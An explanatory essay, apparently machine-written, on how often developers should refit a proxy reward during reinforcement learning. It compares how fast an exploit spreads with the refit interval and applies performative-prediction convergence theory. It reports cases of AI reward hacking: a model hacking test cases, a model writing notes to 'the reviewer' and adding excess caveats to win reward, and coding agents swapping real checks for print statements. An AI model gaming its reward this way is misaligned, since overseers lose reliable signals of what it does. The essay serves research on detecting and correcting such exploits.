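# Refit frequency and the speed of exploit onset in repeatedly corrected proxies

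## The refit loop and the two speeds that matter

Developers can rarely train an AI system directly on what they want from it, so they train it on a proxy, a measurable reward or score that stands in for the goal. The proxy might be whether a program passes its tests, or a second model's estimate of how much a person would like an answer. Because proxies are imperfect, training may turn up an exploit, a behaviour that earns high proxy reward without doing what the developers meant the proxy to measure. A common remedy is to refit the proxy by correcting it on the system's recent behaviour, then resume training and repeat. Whether this works against an exploit that appears suddenly depends largely on how fast the exploit spreads through the system's outputs and how often people refit the proxy.

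In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs and receives a numerical reward for each, and training adjusts its parameters to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to each possible output. When no automatic test exists, developers collect people's preferences between pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict them. Researchers call exploiting any such reward "reward hacking".

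Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, formally defined the idea. A proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three equally important rooms. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, a robot that cleans the attic outscores one that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen, although the second robot does twice as much good. Rewarding the bedroom as well, which amounts to a small refit, removes the conflict. But that fix works because the robot has only a handful of possible policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, every proxy is hackable unless it or the true reward is constant. So the goal of refitting has to be a proxy that is good enough for the outputs the policy currently produces,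 rather than a flawless one.

### The loop, step by step

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, wrote the loop out as an algorithm. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) One round goes like this:

1. The current policy writes two answers to each of a set of prompts, 1,000 of them in their experiments.
2. A judge marks the better answer in each pair. In ordinary use the judges are people; Wolf and colleagues used a much larger reward model in their place.
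3. The developers pool the new comparisons with those from earlier rounds, or keep only the new ones, and train a fresh reward model on them. This is the refit.
4. The policy trains against the new reward model for a fixed number of steps, 6,000 in their case, with a small penalty for moving away from a reference policy.
5. The next round begins with samples from the policy that results. Some versions carry on training that policy, and others restart from the original one.

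Step 1 matters because training pushes the policy towards outputs unlike those the developers used to fit the reward model. The reward model's scores for these new outputs are extrapolations. Fresh samples extend the data to cover the policy's current outputs again.

For coding agents, the proxy is often a test suite rather than a reward model, and refitting means repairing the suite. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) described adding a judge that screens out tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests, and a monitor for behaviour such as looking up the original fix online. They described the process as a cycle in which the policy outgrows its verifier, hacking may follow, a better verifier restores useful guidance, and that guidance then runs out too.

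The loop does not always run on a schedule, either. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company noticed in February 2026 that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. The model was also adding excessive caveats to earn a reward intended for honesty. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from three days earlier, changed the training environments and resumed training. By spring, reward hacks and misconfigurations had begun to appear faster than the company could filter or fix them, partly because a person had to judge every environment that the automated review flagged.

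### The case for continual correction, and the objection

The optimistic argument is that frequent refits keep the proxy accurate for the outputs the policy produces. Just after a refit, the proxy is accurate for the outputs the policy tends to produce at that point. Each training step changes the policy only a little, so if the next refit comes soon enough, the proxy is still accurate for the policy's outputs, and the refit updates it to match the changed policy. The proxy can be badly wrong about very different outputs without causing harm, because it is corrected before the policy produces them. A fixed proxy is never corrected, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* showed experimentally that optimizing too hard against a fixed reward model can lower the true score.

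Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) give an early formal version of the refit loop in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about many attributes of the world but can include only some of them in the proxy. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, optimizing any fixed proxy of this kind eventually leaves the person arbitrarily worse off. If the person instead replaces the proxy at regular intervals, each time including the attributes that matter most at the margin, the person's true utility rises over every interval, provided the system's speed multiplied by the interval's length is small enough.

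The guarantee also requires the system to be "efficient", meaning that it gives up an unnamed attribute only to gain on a named one. This is a strong assumption about a policy in training, and without it, the choice with the best worst case is to switch the system off at once. The condition on speed and interval is more useful here because it contains the comparison that decides most practical cases. Halving the interval helps exactly as much as halving the speed, and neither is very informative without the other.

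The objection is to the premise that behaviour changes gradually. Skalse and colleagues noted that reward hacking can occur suddenly, and pointed to published training curves in which proxy and true reward rise together until the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps climbing. If most of that collapse happens between two refits, the policy will have left the region where the proxy was accurate before anyone checks. The sudden change may also violate the condition under which repeated refitting converges.

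Two other worries have little to do with speed. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that repairing an evaluator changes which behaviour is rewarded, so the policy may shift to a different or better-hidden exploit instead of ceasing to exploit the evaluator. Refitting also requires a judge who can recognise the exploit. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that people can find and fix faults iteratively while they can read a transcript and see what is wrong, but not reliably once the system is smarter than they are. Hubinger thought people could still do this with the models of late 2025. An exploit that no judge can recognise will survive refitting, however frequent. The rest of the argument about frequency applies to exploits that people can spot once they have seen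 examples.

### Prevalence, transition width and refit interval

Three quantities make "sudden" precise.

*Prevalence* (p) is the share of the policy's outputs that use the exploit. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded prevalence at every training step of several hundred coding runs, and dated the onset of hacking to the first step where at least half of the sampled outputs were hacks.

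*Transition width* (w) is the number of training steps in which prevalence rises from 10% to 90% while the proxy stays fixed.

*Refit interval* (T) is the number of training steps between two refits.

The 10% floor is a convention, but a sensible one. A round like that of Wolf and colleagues yields 2,000 answers, so an exploit at 10% prevalence would appear about 200 times, and a competent judge would be unlikely to miss it. Attempts that earn nothing do not count towards prevalence. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) describes coding runs in which many outputs tried to rewrite the test function from the first step, but failed. These attempts became less common, then returned in a form that worked, with print statements in place of the real checks, and took over the run. Only this second wave counts as an exploit here, and w is its width.

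Suppose an exploit has a transition width of 20 steps and its prevalence rises by four percentage points per step.

Suppose first that the developers refit every 200 steps. If the exploit starts at a random moment in the schedule, the chance that a refit falls inside the 20-step transition is one in ten. In the other nine cases, the whole rise happens between two refits, and the policy then trains for another 90 steps on average with the exploit in more than nine outputs out of ten. The next refit has few useful comparisons, because a pair can teach the reward model to prefer honest work to the exploit only if it contains one of each. If the two answers are independent and the exploit's prevalence is p, the chance of that is 2p(1 − p), which is 50% when p is 50% and about 2% when p is 99%.

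With a refit every 2 steps, ten refits fall inside the same transition, five of them before prevalence passes one half. Prevalence rises by only eight points between refits, so there is still time for a third correction if the first two fail.

The exploit is the same under both schedules, and so is a plot of the uncorrected run. A rise that takes 20 steps looks like a cliff on a plot of 10,000 training steps, but like a moderate slope on a plot of 60. The apparent steepness depends on the chosen axis, while the number of chances to intervene depends on T/w. The table also illustrates this with a slower exploit, which has a width of 2,000 steps.

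| Transition width w | Refit interval T | T/w | Refits during the transition | Rise in prevalence between refits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 10 | usually none (1 chance in 10 of one) | usually the full 80 points |
| 20 | 2 | 0.1 | 10 | 8 points |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 3 | usually none (1 chance in 3 of one) | usually the full 80 points |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.1 | 10 | 8 points |

The third row uses the interval from Wolf and colleagues' experiments. An exploit that needs 2,000 steps to take over would look gradual on almost any plot, but at that interval it would usually finish taking over between two refits. The second and fourth rows have the same ratio and give the developers the same opportunities, although one exploit is a hundred times faster than the other.

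The ratio counts only opportunities. It assumes that training waits while people judge the samples and refit the proxy; if training continues in the meantime, part of the transition also passes during that delay. The width w is also not a fixed property of an exploit. Deng and colleagues found that the same starting policy could follow very different hacking trajectories when they changed the learning rate, the order of the prompts or the number of outputs sampled per prompt. A width measured under one training recipe may therefore be a poor guide to the width under another.

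### Two meanings of "shorter steps"

Advice to take shorter steps in the loop is ambiguous. It can mean changing the proxy less at each refit or training the policy for fewer steps between refits. People easily confuse the two because both sound cautious, but they affect an exploit differently.

Wolf and colleagues tested several ways of changing the proxy less. In one, the policy trains on the average score of all the reward models so far, rather than on the newest alone. This can help because averaging dampens each model's quirks. But if only the newest of four reward models penalises an exploit, by 8 points, the average penalty is only 2 points. The refit interval is still 6,000 steps, so the exploit has as long to spread as before, against a weaker correction.

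Cutting the interval between refits from 6,000 steps to 600 changes the other quantity. Each refit can change the proxy as much as the evidence warrants, and three refits, sometimes four, now occur during the rise of an exploit with a width of 2,000 steps. This requires either ten times as much sampling and judging or less data in each round.

Developers can combine the two by refitting often and making a small change each time. Whether that keeps pace depends on how much those changes add up to over the width of the transition. Developers can also slow the policy, for example with a lower learning rate, so that it moves less in each step. This leaves T unchanged and would normally increase w, and in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model it has the same benefit as a shorter interval.

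### Within one run, or from one model to the next

All of this assumes a single training run, in which each step updates the previous policy. However steeply prevalence rises, the run passes through intermediate policies, and in principle somebody could have stopped at any of them and refitted the proxy.

In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, applies the optimistic argument to successive models: "We can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models." The claim has some precedent in Claude Sonnet 3.7. Leike's own essay, *Alignment is not solved*, lists that model's tendency to hack test cases among the worrying signs in early models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. Anthropic did not detect the tendency until late in the model's training, and has since built monitoring tools that it revises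 with each generation.

But the interval there is a whole model, so the quantities defined above do not apply. If an exploit appears in 2% of one model's outputs and 40% of its successor's, no sequence of training steps connects the two rates, because the developers trained the models separately. Such a generation jump has a size but no transition width, and refitting more often during the older model's run would not have split the jump into smaller ones.

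## Why repeated refitting converges and how a jump stops it

Comparing w with T gives the number of chances to correct an exploit, but not whether the refit loop converges, oscillates or diverges. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) provides the theory that separates these outcomes, for predictive models whose use alters what they predict. In the paper's example, a bank charges a higher interest rate to applicants its model rates as risky, which makes them more likely to default. When the bank retrains the model on the resulting loans, its rates change and the data shift again.

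### The retraining theorem

Write θ for the parameters of a model, and D(θ) for the data that appear once people use it. The function D is the distribution map. In the procedure that Perdomo and colleagues call repeated risk minimization, each round applies the rule

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average loss ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θₜ).

Each refit replaces the old model with the best fit to the data that the old model brought about. A stable point is a model that refitting leaves unchanged, because it is already the best fit to the data it brings about.

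Three numbers decide whether the rounds reach such a point.

- *Sensitivity* (ε): moving the model by one unit moves the data by at most ε units. The distance between two sets of data is the Wasserstein-1 or "earth mover's" distance, the least average distance over which one would have to carry probability to turn one distribution into the other.
- *Strong convexity* (γ): as a function of θ, the loss curves upwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with second derivative γ. At distance r from the best fit, its gradient is therefore at least γr.
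- *Smoothness* (β): moving a data point by one unit changes the gradient of the loss by at most β. Perdomo and colleagues put the same limit on changes in θ.

The theorem guarantees that repeated refitting converges to a unique stable point from any start if the ratio ρ = εβ/γ is below 1. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give a short proof in *Performative Prediction*, a survey with the same main title as the earlier paper. Let G(θ) be the model that results from refitting on D(θ), and take any two starting models θ and φ.

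1. G(φ) is the best fit to D(φ), so the average gradient there is zero.
2. Keep the model at G(φ) but swap the data for D(θ). The data move by at most ε times the distance between θ and φ, and each unit of movement changes the gradient by at most β. The gradient at G(φ) is now at most εβ times that distance.
3. The best fit to the new data is G(θ). By strong convexity, a small gradient at G(φ) means that G(θ) is close by: the distance from G(φ) to G(θ) is at most εβ/γ times the distance from φ to θ.

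Each refit therefore multiplies the distance to the stable point by ρ or less. Shrinking that distance a hundredfold takes at most 7 refits when ρ is 0.5, 44 when it is 0.9 and 459 when it is 0.99.

Examples with a single parameter θ cover the possible outcomes. The loss is the squared error (y − θ)², and all the data sit at y = 1 + εθ. For squared error β equals γ, so ρ equals ε, and each refit replaces θ with 1 + εθ. With ε = 0.5, refits from 0 go to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and on towards the stable point at 2. With ε = 1, they go to 1, 2, 3 and so on, and there is no stable point. With ε = 2, they go to 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, moving away from the stable point at −1.

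Perdomo and colleagues use this family to prove that the bound on ρ cannot be relaxed in general. Strong convexity is also necessary. Suppose the loss is βyθ, a straight line in θ, with θ between −1 and 1 and the data at εθ. Refits then jump between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is, because a straight line has its minimum at an endpoint.

The conditions are for the worst case, though, so a particular loop may converge without meeting them. Perdomo and colleagues simulated credit scoring on 18,357 loan records, with applicants who adjusted three of their ten features to look safer. They also ran a version with one gradient step per round instead of a full refit. It converged for small ε, although none of the values they tried met the theorem's condition for that version.

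### Putting the proxy in the model's place

In the refit loop, θ stands for the parameters of the proxy, here a reward model, and D(θ) for the judged answers of a policy trained against it. One round of the rule is one refit. Wolf and colleagues mention research on feedback loops caused by deployed models as related work. The refit loop matches the theorem's setting only loosely, because the theorem needs a small ε. Nothing guarantees one here, since a slight change in the reward model can lead training to a very different policy.

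The convergence guarantee also assumes a strongly convex loss, but reward models are neural networks, whose loss is not convex in their parameters. Even for a linear predictor, neither of the two most common losses, log loss and squared error, is strongly convex at every data point unless one adds a regularizer, as Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*. Reward models usually train on a form of log loss.

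Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the distribution map as stateless, meaning that the same model leads to the same data whenever it is deployed. A policy carried over from the previous round doesn't fit this description, because its behaviour depends on every earlier proxy it trained against as well as the current one. Restarting from the original policy each round brings the loop closer to the theorem's assumptions.

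The assumption that matters most for refit frequency is that the policy finishes adapting to the current proxy before each refit, since the rule draws its data from D(θₜ). This means that T is far longer than w, and any exploit has finished rising before the refit. The theorem therefore describes the schedule that gives developers the fewest chances to intervene during the rise, and gives conditions under which even that schedule eventually converges. If T is short, the policy is still adapting when the refit happens, and the theory needs an extension to lagging responses.

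Real refits also rely on samples. Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, solved a case in which the mean of the data moves by μ for each unit of θ and every refit uses the same number of samples, N. As refits continue, the expected squared distance from the stable point levels off at dv/(N(1 − μ²)), where d is the number of parameters and v is the variance of the data in each dimension. Raising μ from 0.5 to 0.95 increases this limit more than sevenfold, so a loop close to the edge of convergence is noisier as well as slower.

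Refitting can also converge to a poor result. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken a stable point to an echo chamber, because the data it produces never contradict it. Kabra and Patel calculate the shortfall for a case in which the spread of the data also depends on θ, growing by c per unit of θ. The loss at the stable point then exceeds the lowest achievable loss by a fraction c²/(1 − μ)², so it is double the lowest achievable loss when c and μ are both 0.5. A reward model could get stuck like this by underrating some good kind of answer. The policy then never gives such answers, so no comparison corrects the mistake.

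### A response that jumps

All of this needs a finite ε, and Perdomo and colleagues give a simple example without one. In the version that Farina and Perdomo use, θ lies between 0 and 1 and the loss is again squared error. The data are at 1 when θ is at most 1/2, and at 0 when θ is larger. Each refit moves θ to wherever the data are. If θ starts at 1, the data are at 0, so the refit sets θ to 0. The data then move to 1 and the next refit sets θ back to 1, so the refits alternate between 0 and 1 without end.

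Let θ be the penalty that a proxy places on an exploit, and let the data be the exploit's prevalence. Using the exploit raises the proxy score whenever the penalty is 1/2 or less, and each refit sets the penalty equal to the prevalence in the latest samples. With no penalty, every output uses the exploit. The refit then raises the penalty to 1, and the exploit disappears. The new samples contain no examples of it, so the next refit drops the penalty to 0 and the exploit comes back. No actual reward model sets penalties this crudely, but one that trains only on the latest comparisons could lose a penalty in a similar way once those comparisons no longer include the exploit.

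Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell an argument that explains why the threshold example has no stable point. The economists Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon made it in the 1950s about public forecasts. If the refitted θ is plotted against the current θ in a unit square, the stable points are where the graph meets the diagonal. Any unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge has to meet the diagonal. The graph of the threshold example runs along the top of the square as far as 1/2, then jumps to the bottom, so the diagonal passes through the gap without meeting the graph.

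Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable point exists for any finite ε, however large, provided that the loss is convex and continuous and the parameters stay within a bounded region. Under these conditions, a steep response without a jump still has a stable point, though refits may fail to reach it.

### Where jumps come from

Whether a policy's response jumps depends on how strictly the policy maximises reward. In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) proves that the map from rewards to optimal policies is discontinuous wherever two or more actions tie for best. An arbitrarily small bonus for one tied action makes it the only optimal choice, and all the probability moves to that action. The exploit and honest work tie in this way at the threshold of 1/2.

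Xu also proves that an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping choices random, restores continuity. The optimal policy then chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(value/weight), where the weight sets how much the bonus counts. When two actions are nearly tied, the policy splits its choices between them in proportions that change smoothly with their values, so it sometimes picks the worse one.

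Research on people who adapt to classifiers supports the same conclusion. In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) analysed applicants who know the decision rule exactly and respond perfectly. These applicants either move just far enough to pass or do not move at all, which leaves a break in the distribution at the cutoff. If some of the population does not respond strategically, there may be no stable points. Adding noise to each applicant's response smooths the combined response and restores the stable points.

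Jagadeesan and colleagues also compared these predictions with real data. American credit scores showed no break at 620, a common cutoff for cheaper loans. Scores on New York's high school exit exams did show breaks, because teachers could raise a paper's score just over a cutoff while grading it. The breaks disappeared after a 2012 grading reform. The teachers knew the rule and controlled the outcome, which is closer to the position of a policy that has trained for a long time against a fixed proxy.

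The people who run the loop can also cause jumps. Farina and Perdomo note that jumps are common wherever decision-makers act on a cutoff, as when schools give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below some level. A developer who discards every output that a monitor scores above a fixed limit creates the same kind of jump.

### Smoothing the threshold

A smoothed version of the example separates steepness from discontinuity. Let σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the logistic function, and put the data at

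y = 1 − σ((θ − 1/2)/s).

This has the form of Xu's smoothed policy. If the exploit's advantage over honest work is 1/2 − θ and the entropy bonus has weight s, then y is the prevalence of the exploit in the optimal policy. The response is steep when s is small, and it becomes a threshold again as s approaches zero.

The only stable point is at θ = 1/2, where y is also 1/2. In the exploit reading, half the outputs exploit the proxy once refitting has converged. The curve is steepest at this point, where it slopes downwards with magnitude 1/(4s). Because the loss is squared error, ρ equals this magnitude, and full refits contract only if s exceeds 1/4. When s = 0.05, the magnitude is 5, and full refits starting from θ = 0.6 go to 0.119, then 0.9995, then 0.00005, and then alternate almost exactly as they do at the threshold.

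Now suppose that each refit moves the proxy only a fraction η of the way to the new best fit:

θₜ₊₁ = (1 − η)θₜ + ηyₜ.

Near the stable point, each partial refit multiplies the remaining error by 1 − η(1 + 1/(4s)). The error shrinks if this factor is between −1 and 1, which requires η to be below 2/(1 + 1/(4s)). For s = 0.05, the limit is 1/3. With η = 0.25, the factor is −0.5, and successive partial refits move the proxy from 0.6 to 0.480, 0.510, 0.495 and 0.502. With η = 0.5, the factor is −2, and the proxy eventually alternates between about 0.35 and 0.65 while the prevalence alternates between about 95% and 5%. The response is nowhere steeper than at the stable point, so keeping η below the same limit guarantees convergence from any start.

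| s | Steepest slope | Full refits | Partial refits converge if η is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | converge | any η up to 1 works |
| 0.05 | 5 | alternate | 1/3 |
| 0.01 | 25 | alternate | 1/13 |
| 0.0001 | 2,500 | alternate | about 1/1,250 |
| 0 (a true jump) | infinite | alternate | no η works |

The fourth row is more plausible than it may seem. Wolf and colleagues gave their penalty for moving away from the reference policy a weight of 0.0001. Such a penalty leads to the same logistic form, with a shifted midpoint but the same steepest slope. If their policies had trained to the optimum, and θ had been in the same units as the reward, a partial refit would have needed an η below about 1/1,250 to converge. At half that value, the proxy would take more than 1,700 refits to move from 1 to 1/2, whereas the experiments ran for four rounds. Training for 6,000 steps presumably stops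 well short of the optimum and gives a gentler slope, but a small penalty combined with long training makes the slope steeper.

### What partial refits can and cannot fix

Developers can make partial refits without setting η directly. Kabra and Patel analyse retraining with a penalty of weight λ on the squared distance from the previous model. For squared error, this is a partial refit with η = 1/(1 + λ), so the example with s = 0.05 needs λ above 2. Pooling all past data has a similar effect. In these examples, the best fit to the pooled data is the average of the data, and the newest of t batches moves that average only 1/t of the way towards its own.

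A regularizer that pulls the proxy towards a fixed value can also make refitting converge. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, warn that such regularization can bring ρ below 1 at the expense of eliminating the meaningful equilibria. This happens in the exploit example with s = 0.05 when 5θ² is added to the squared error, which makes the fit favour a penalty θ near zero. Full refits then converge, but to a penalty of about 0.17, at which the exploit appears in 99.9% of outputs. Regularizing the distance from the previous proxy does not eliminate the meaningful equilibria, because that term is zero once the proxy stops moving.

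Partial refits work here because the feedback is self-correcting. A higher penalty lowers the prevalence, which leads to a lower penalty at the next refit. Partial refits don't help when the feedback reinforces itself. With the data at 1 + 2θ, where full refits diverged, each partial refit multiplies the distance from the stable point by 1 + η. This factor is above 1 for every positive η, so making smaller changes slows the divergence but doesn't stop it.

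With many parameters, both kinds of feedback can occur together, and there is probably no efficient method that finds a stable point in every case. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that once ρ is slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable point is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, and computer scientists expect that no efficient method exists for that problem. This holds even when the loss is quadratic and the response is a linear function of θ. They also prove that any method needs exponentially many refits in the worst case. Specific loops may be far easier, as the one-number example is, but no general theorem guarantees this when ρ exceeds 1.

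Even self-correcting feedback is not enough to make refitting converge at a true jump. In the earlier threshold example, with η = 0.1 and a starting value of θ = 0.6, partial refits move the proxy to 0.54, 0.486, 0.537 and 0.484, and it eventually alternates between 0.526 and 0.474. Once the proxy has crossed the threshold, it stays within η/2 of it but crosses again at every refit, and each crossing switches the data from 0 to 1 or back. Reducing η to 0.01 keeps the proxy within 0.005 of the threshold, but the prevalence of the exploit still switches between 0 and 1.

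This is hard to detect from the loss. Under full refits, the squared error on the data each proxy brings about is always 1. Under partial refits with η = 0.1, it settles at about 0.28, close to 0.25, the lowest value any proxy can achieve here. A developer who watched only the proxy's parameters and loss might conclude that the loop had almost converged, even though the exploit took over the whole policy every second round.

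Shrinking η over time, as pooling does, brings the proxy ever closer to 1/2, but 1/2 is not a stable point, and the behaviour keeps flipping. Farina and Perdomo obtain a form of stability at a jump, but only on average over a random mixture of proxies.

Smaller changes to the proxy can therefore make refitting converge when the policy's response is steep and self-correcting, but not when it is discontinuous. Both results apply to a policy that finishes adapting before each refit. The flip from 0 to 1 is between two completed responses, and a policy in training needs time to move from one to the other.

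## Convergence results for responses that lag or jump

The retraining theorem assumes that the policy finishes adapting to each proxy before the next refit. When refits come sooner, the policy's lag can affect whether the loop converges and where it ends up.

### Slow and fast decision-makers

Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, studied a decision-maker and a population of strategic agents who each learn at their own pace. In one of their examples, a spam filter stays in place for months, and spammers do best to write emails that get past that particular filter. If the company instead retrains the filter every couple of hours while the spammers change their emails once a week, their clicks over the week depend on the retrained filter. Their best email is then one that still does well after the filter has reacted to it.

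The slower side in effect moves first, because the faster side has time to respond fully to each of the slower side's moves. Zrnic and colleagues prove that a decision-maker who updates more slowly than the agents ends up at the equilibrium of the game in which the decision-maker moves first, while one who updates faster ends up at the equilibrium of the game in which the agents move first.

Their linear regression model shows how much this can matter. In a simple version, a model predicts an outcome by multiplying one feature by a weight. The outcome equals the feature's honest value, which has mean 0 and variance 1. Agents want high predictions and can add a shift of up to 2 to the feature. If everyone adds a shift m, the best weight is 1/(1 + m²), and each agent's prediction rises by m/(1 + m²).

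- With a slow decision-maker, the agents face a fixed weight, so they take the full shift of 2. The best weight is then 1/5. The agents gain 0.4, and the decision-maker's loss (half the squared error) is 0.4.
- With a fast decision-maker, a shift of 2 still leads to a weight of 1/5, but a shift of 1 leads to a weight of 1/2. The agents settle on 1 and gain 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.25.

Both sides are better off in the second case, but the agents reach it only if they learn from what they gain after the model has reacted. Ordinary training scores each output with the current proxy, before the refit. While the weight is fixed, a larger shift always earns more, so a policy trained this way would move on to 2 however quickly people refitted the model. The result is therefore weak evidence that fast refits would make a policy exploit its proxy less.

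Agents who anticipate the reaction can also exploit it. Zrnic and colleagues cite research on ride-sharing drivers who log off together so that the pricing algorithm detects a shortage, then return once fares have risen.

The proofs also require one side to update much more often than the other. The number of fast updates per slow update grows without limit in the proofs and was 100 or 200 in the simulations. In the refit loop, this means T is much longer or much shorter than w, so the results don't cover the values in between. The slow decision-maker in these results tries small random changes to the model and moves towards those that lower its loss once the agents have responded, which isn't refitting in the usual sense.

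Zrnic and colleagues relax the separation in one case, where the agents follow a gradient and continue from where they stopped. A fixed number of agent steps per update is then enough for a slow decision-maker. If the agents instead restart from an arbitrary point each time, the extra loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Therefore, if developers restart the policy at every refit, each round has to be long enough for the policy to adapt from scratch.

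### Refitting while the policy is still moving

In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022) let the new data depend on both the previous data and the current model. They assume that changing either by one unit moves the new data by at most ε units. They compare waiting to refit until the data have almost stopped moving with refitting every round.

Both schedules converge under suitable conditions, so waiting is unnecessary. The impatient institution needs a number of rounds proportional to log(1/δ) to get within a distance δ of the stable point, while the bound for the patient one is proportional to (log(1/δ))².

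The convergence condition for the impatient schedule is ε(1 + β/γ) < 1, which is stricter than the earlier εβ/γ < 1. For squared error, it requires ε below 1/2 rather than 1. Brown and colleagues show that this bound is necessary, using an example in which the data move to 1 + ε(previous data) + εθ. Each refit multiplies the distance between successive models by 2ε, so the loop fails to converge when ε is above 1/2. Waiting longer between refits would not help in this example, because the effect of a one-unit change in θ would build up to ε/(1 − ε) while the model stayed fixed, and this is also above 1 when ε is above 1/2.

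Brown and colleagues also simulated loan applicants in three equal groups. One group reacted to the current model, one to the previous model and one to the model before that. Refitting every round converged sooner at every strength of reaction they tried. Refitting every third round, which let all the groups catch up before each refit, needed fewer refits to converge at the two weaker strengths. The better schedule therefore depends on whether saving time or saving refits matters more.

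Another of their examples is closer to a policy in training. In each round, the data are a mixture of the previous data, with weight 1 − a, and the full response to the current model, with weight a. Here a is the share of the adaptation that the policy completes between two refits. Suppose that the full response is the smoothed threshold from the exploit example, y(θ), and that each refit sets the penalty θ equal to the latest prevalence. Then

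θₜ₊₁ = (1 − a)θₜ + a·y(θₜ).

This is the partial-refit equation with a in place of η. A full refit to a policy that has adapted only partway has the same effect on the proxy as a partial refit to a fully adapted policy. For the steep response with s = 0.05, the loop converges if a is below 1/3.

The share a depends on the refit interval T. If the policy closes a constant fraction of the remaining gap at every step, then a = 1 − 9^(−T/w), because the gap shrinks by a factor of nine, from 90% to 10%, during a rise from 10% to 90%. The limit of 1/3 then corresponds to a refit interval of about 0.18w. The table gives the long-run prevalence of the exploit for several intervals.

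| T/w | Adaptation completed between refits | Prevalence, steep response (s = 0.05) | Prevalence, true jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% | settles at 50% | alternates between 47% and 53% |
| 0.1 | 20% | settles at 50% | alternates between 45% and 55% |
| 0.2 | 36% | alternates between 45% and 55% | alternates between 39% and 61% |
| 0.5 | 67% | alternates between 25% and 75% | alternates between 25% and 75% |
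| 1 | 89% | alternates between 10% and 90% | alternates between 10% and 90% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | alternates between 0% and 100% | alternates between 0% and 100% |

The last column shows that with frequent refits, the prevalence stays close to one half even at a true jump, because the policy does not have time to finish switching. Refitting more often can therefore limit the swings in behaviour even where no stable point exists, which smaller refits could not do.

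The table's results depend on the assumed shape of the lag. A policy that closes a constant fraction of the gap moves fastest at the start, whereas an exploit that begins in very few outputs may spread slowly at first. Brown and colleagues' general theorem doesn't cover the example, because the response is too steep to meet their condition. The 50% prevalence is also not a good outcome, and it results from a rule that lowers the penalty whenever the exploit becomes rarer.

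### When frequent refits make things worse

Frequent refits do not help when the feedback reinforces itself. In the earlier example with data at 1 + 2θ, every refit moves the model further from the stable point. With the same lag added, a single refit after 2w training steps roughly doubles the distance from that point. Refitting every 0.05w steps gives 40 refits over the same period. Each increases the distance by a smaller factor, but together they multiply it by about 52.

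Hardt (2026) analyses a remedy for such feedback in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. He assumes that part of what the model predicts does not depend on the model, such as the quality of a video on a platform whose rankings also influence what people watch. Under this assumption, penalising the squared size of the prediction with a large enough weight λ makes refitting converge, however strong the feedback. In the example, λ = 2 changes each refit from 1 + 2θ to (1 + 2θ)/3, and the refits converge to 1.

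The original stable point was −1, so the penalty has changed the stable point as well as the speed. Hardt shows how to recover the original stable point from any three successive models when the response is a straight line. Unpenalised refits from 0 go to 1, 3 and 7. The second step is twice the first, which gives a slope of 2 and a stable point of (3 − 2 × 1)/(1 − 2) = −1. This works even though the refits diverge. However, the formula would mislead a developer if the response jumps. Applied to the alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, it gives 1/2, which is not a stable point.

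Developers also choose how far to train the proxy before the policy starts responding to it. In 2020, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues called deployment greedy when the learner deploys the model after every gradient update, and lazy when it makes many updates first. According to Farina and Perdomo, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that gradient descent converges when ρ is below 1 and the loss meets the earlier conditions, and that the expected squared distance from the limit after n updates shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Greedy deployment uses each observation sooner but requires deploying more models.

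### Stability for a mixture of models

Most of these convergence results still require a response without jumps. Jagadeesan and colleagues showed that noisy responses can smooth a jump, but the smoothed response may still be very steep. Anagnostides and colleagues' hardness result then applies, since it covers smooth responses with ρ above 1. Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by not looking for a single stable model.

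They look for a stable mixture instead. The developer draws one model at random from a list, deploys it and observes the resulting data. The mixture is stable if no fixed model would have a lower average loss on the data from all these draws. A single stable model is the special case where the list has one entry.

Their method relies on regret, a standard measure in online learning. An algorithm chooses a model in each of n rounds, and each round brings a new loss function. The algorithm's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed model in hindsight. For a no-regret algorithm, regret divided by n goes to zero as n grows, even if an opponent chooses each loss function after seeing the model.

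Farina and Perdomo prove that if a developer runs any no-regret algorithm and then weights the n resulting models equally, the mixture is stable to within the regret divided by n. This holds for any distribution map, including maps with jumps. The proof compares the mixture with an arbitrary fixed alternative model.

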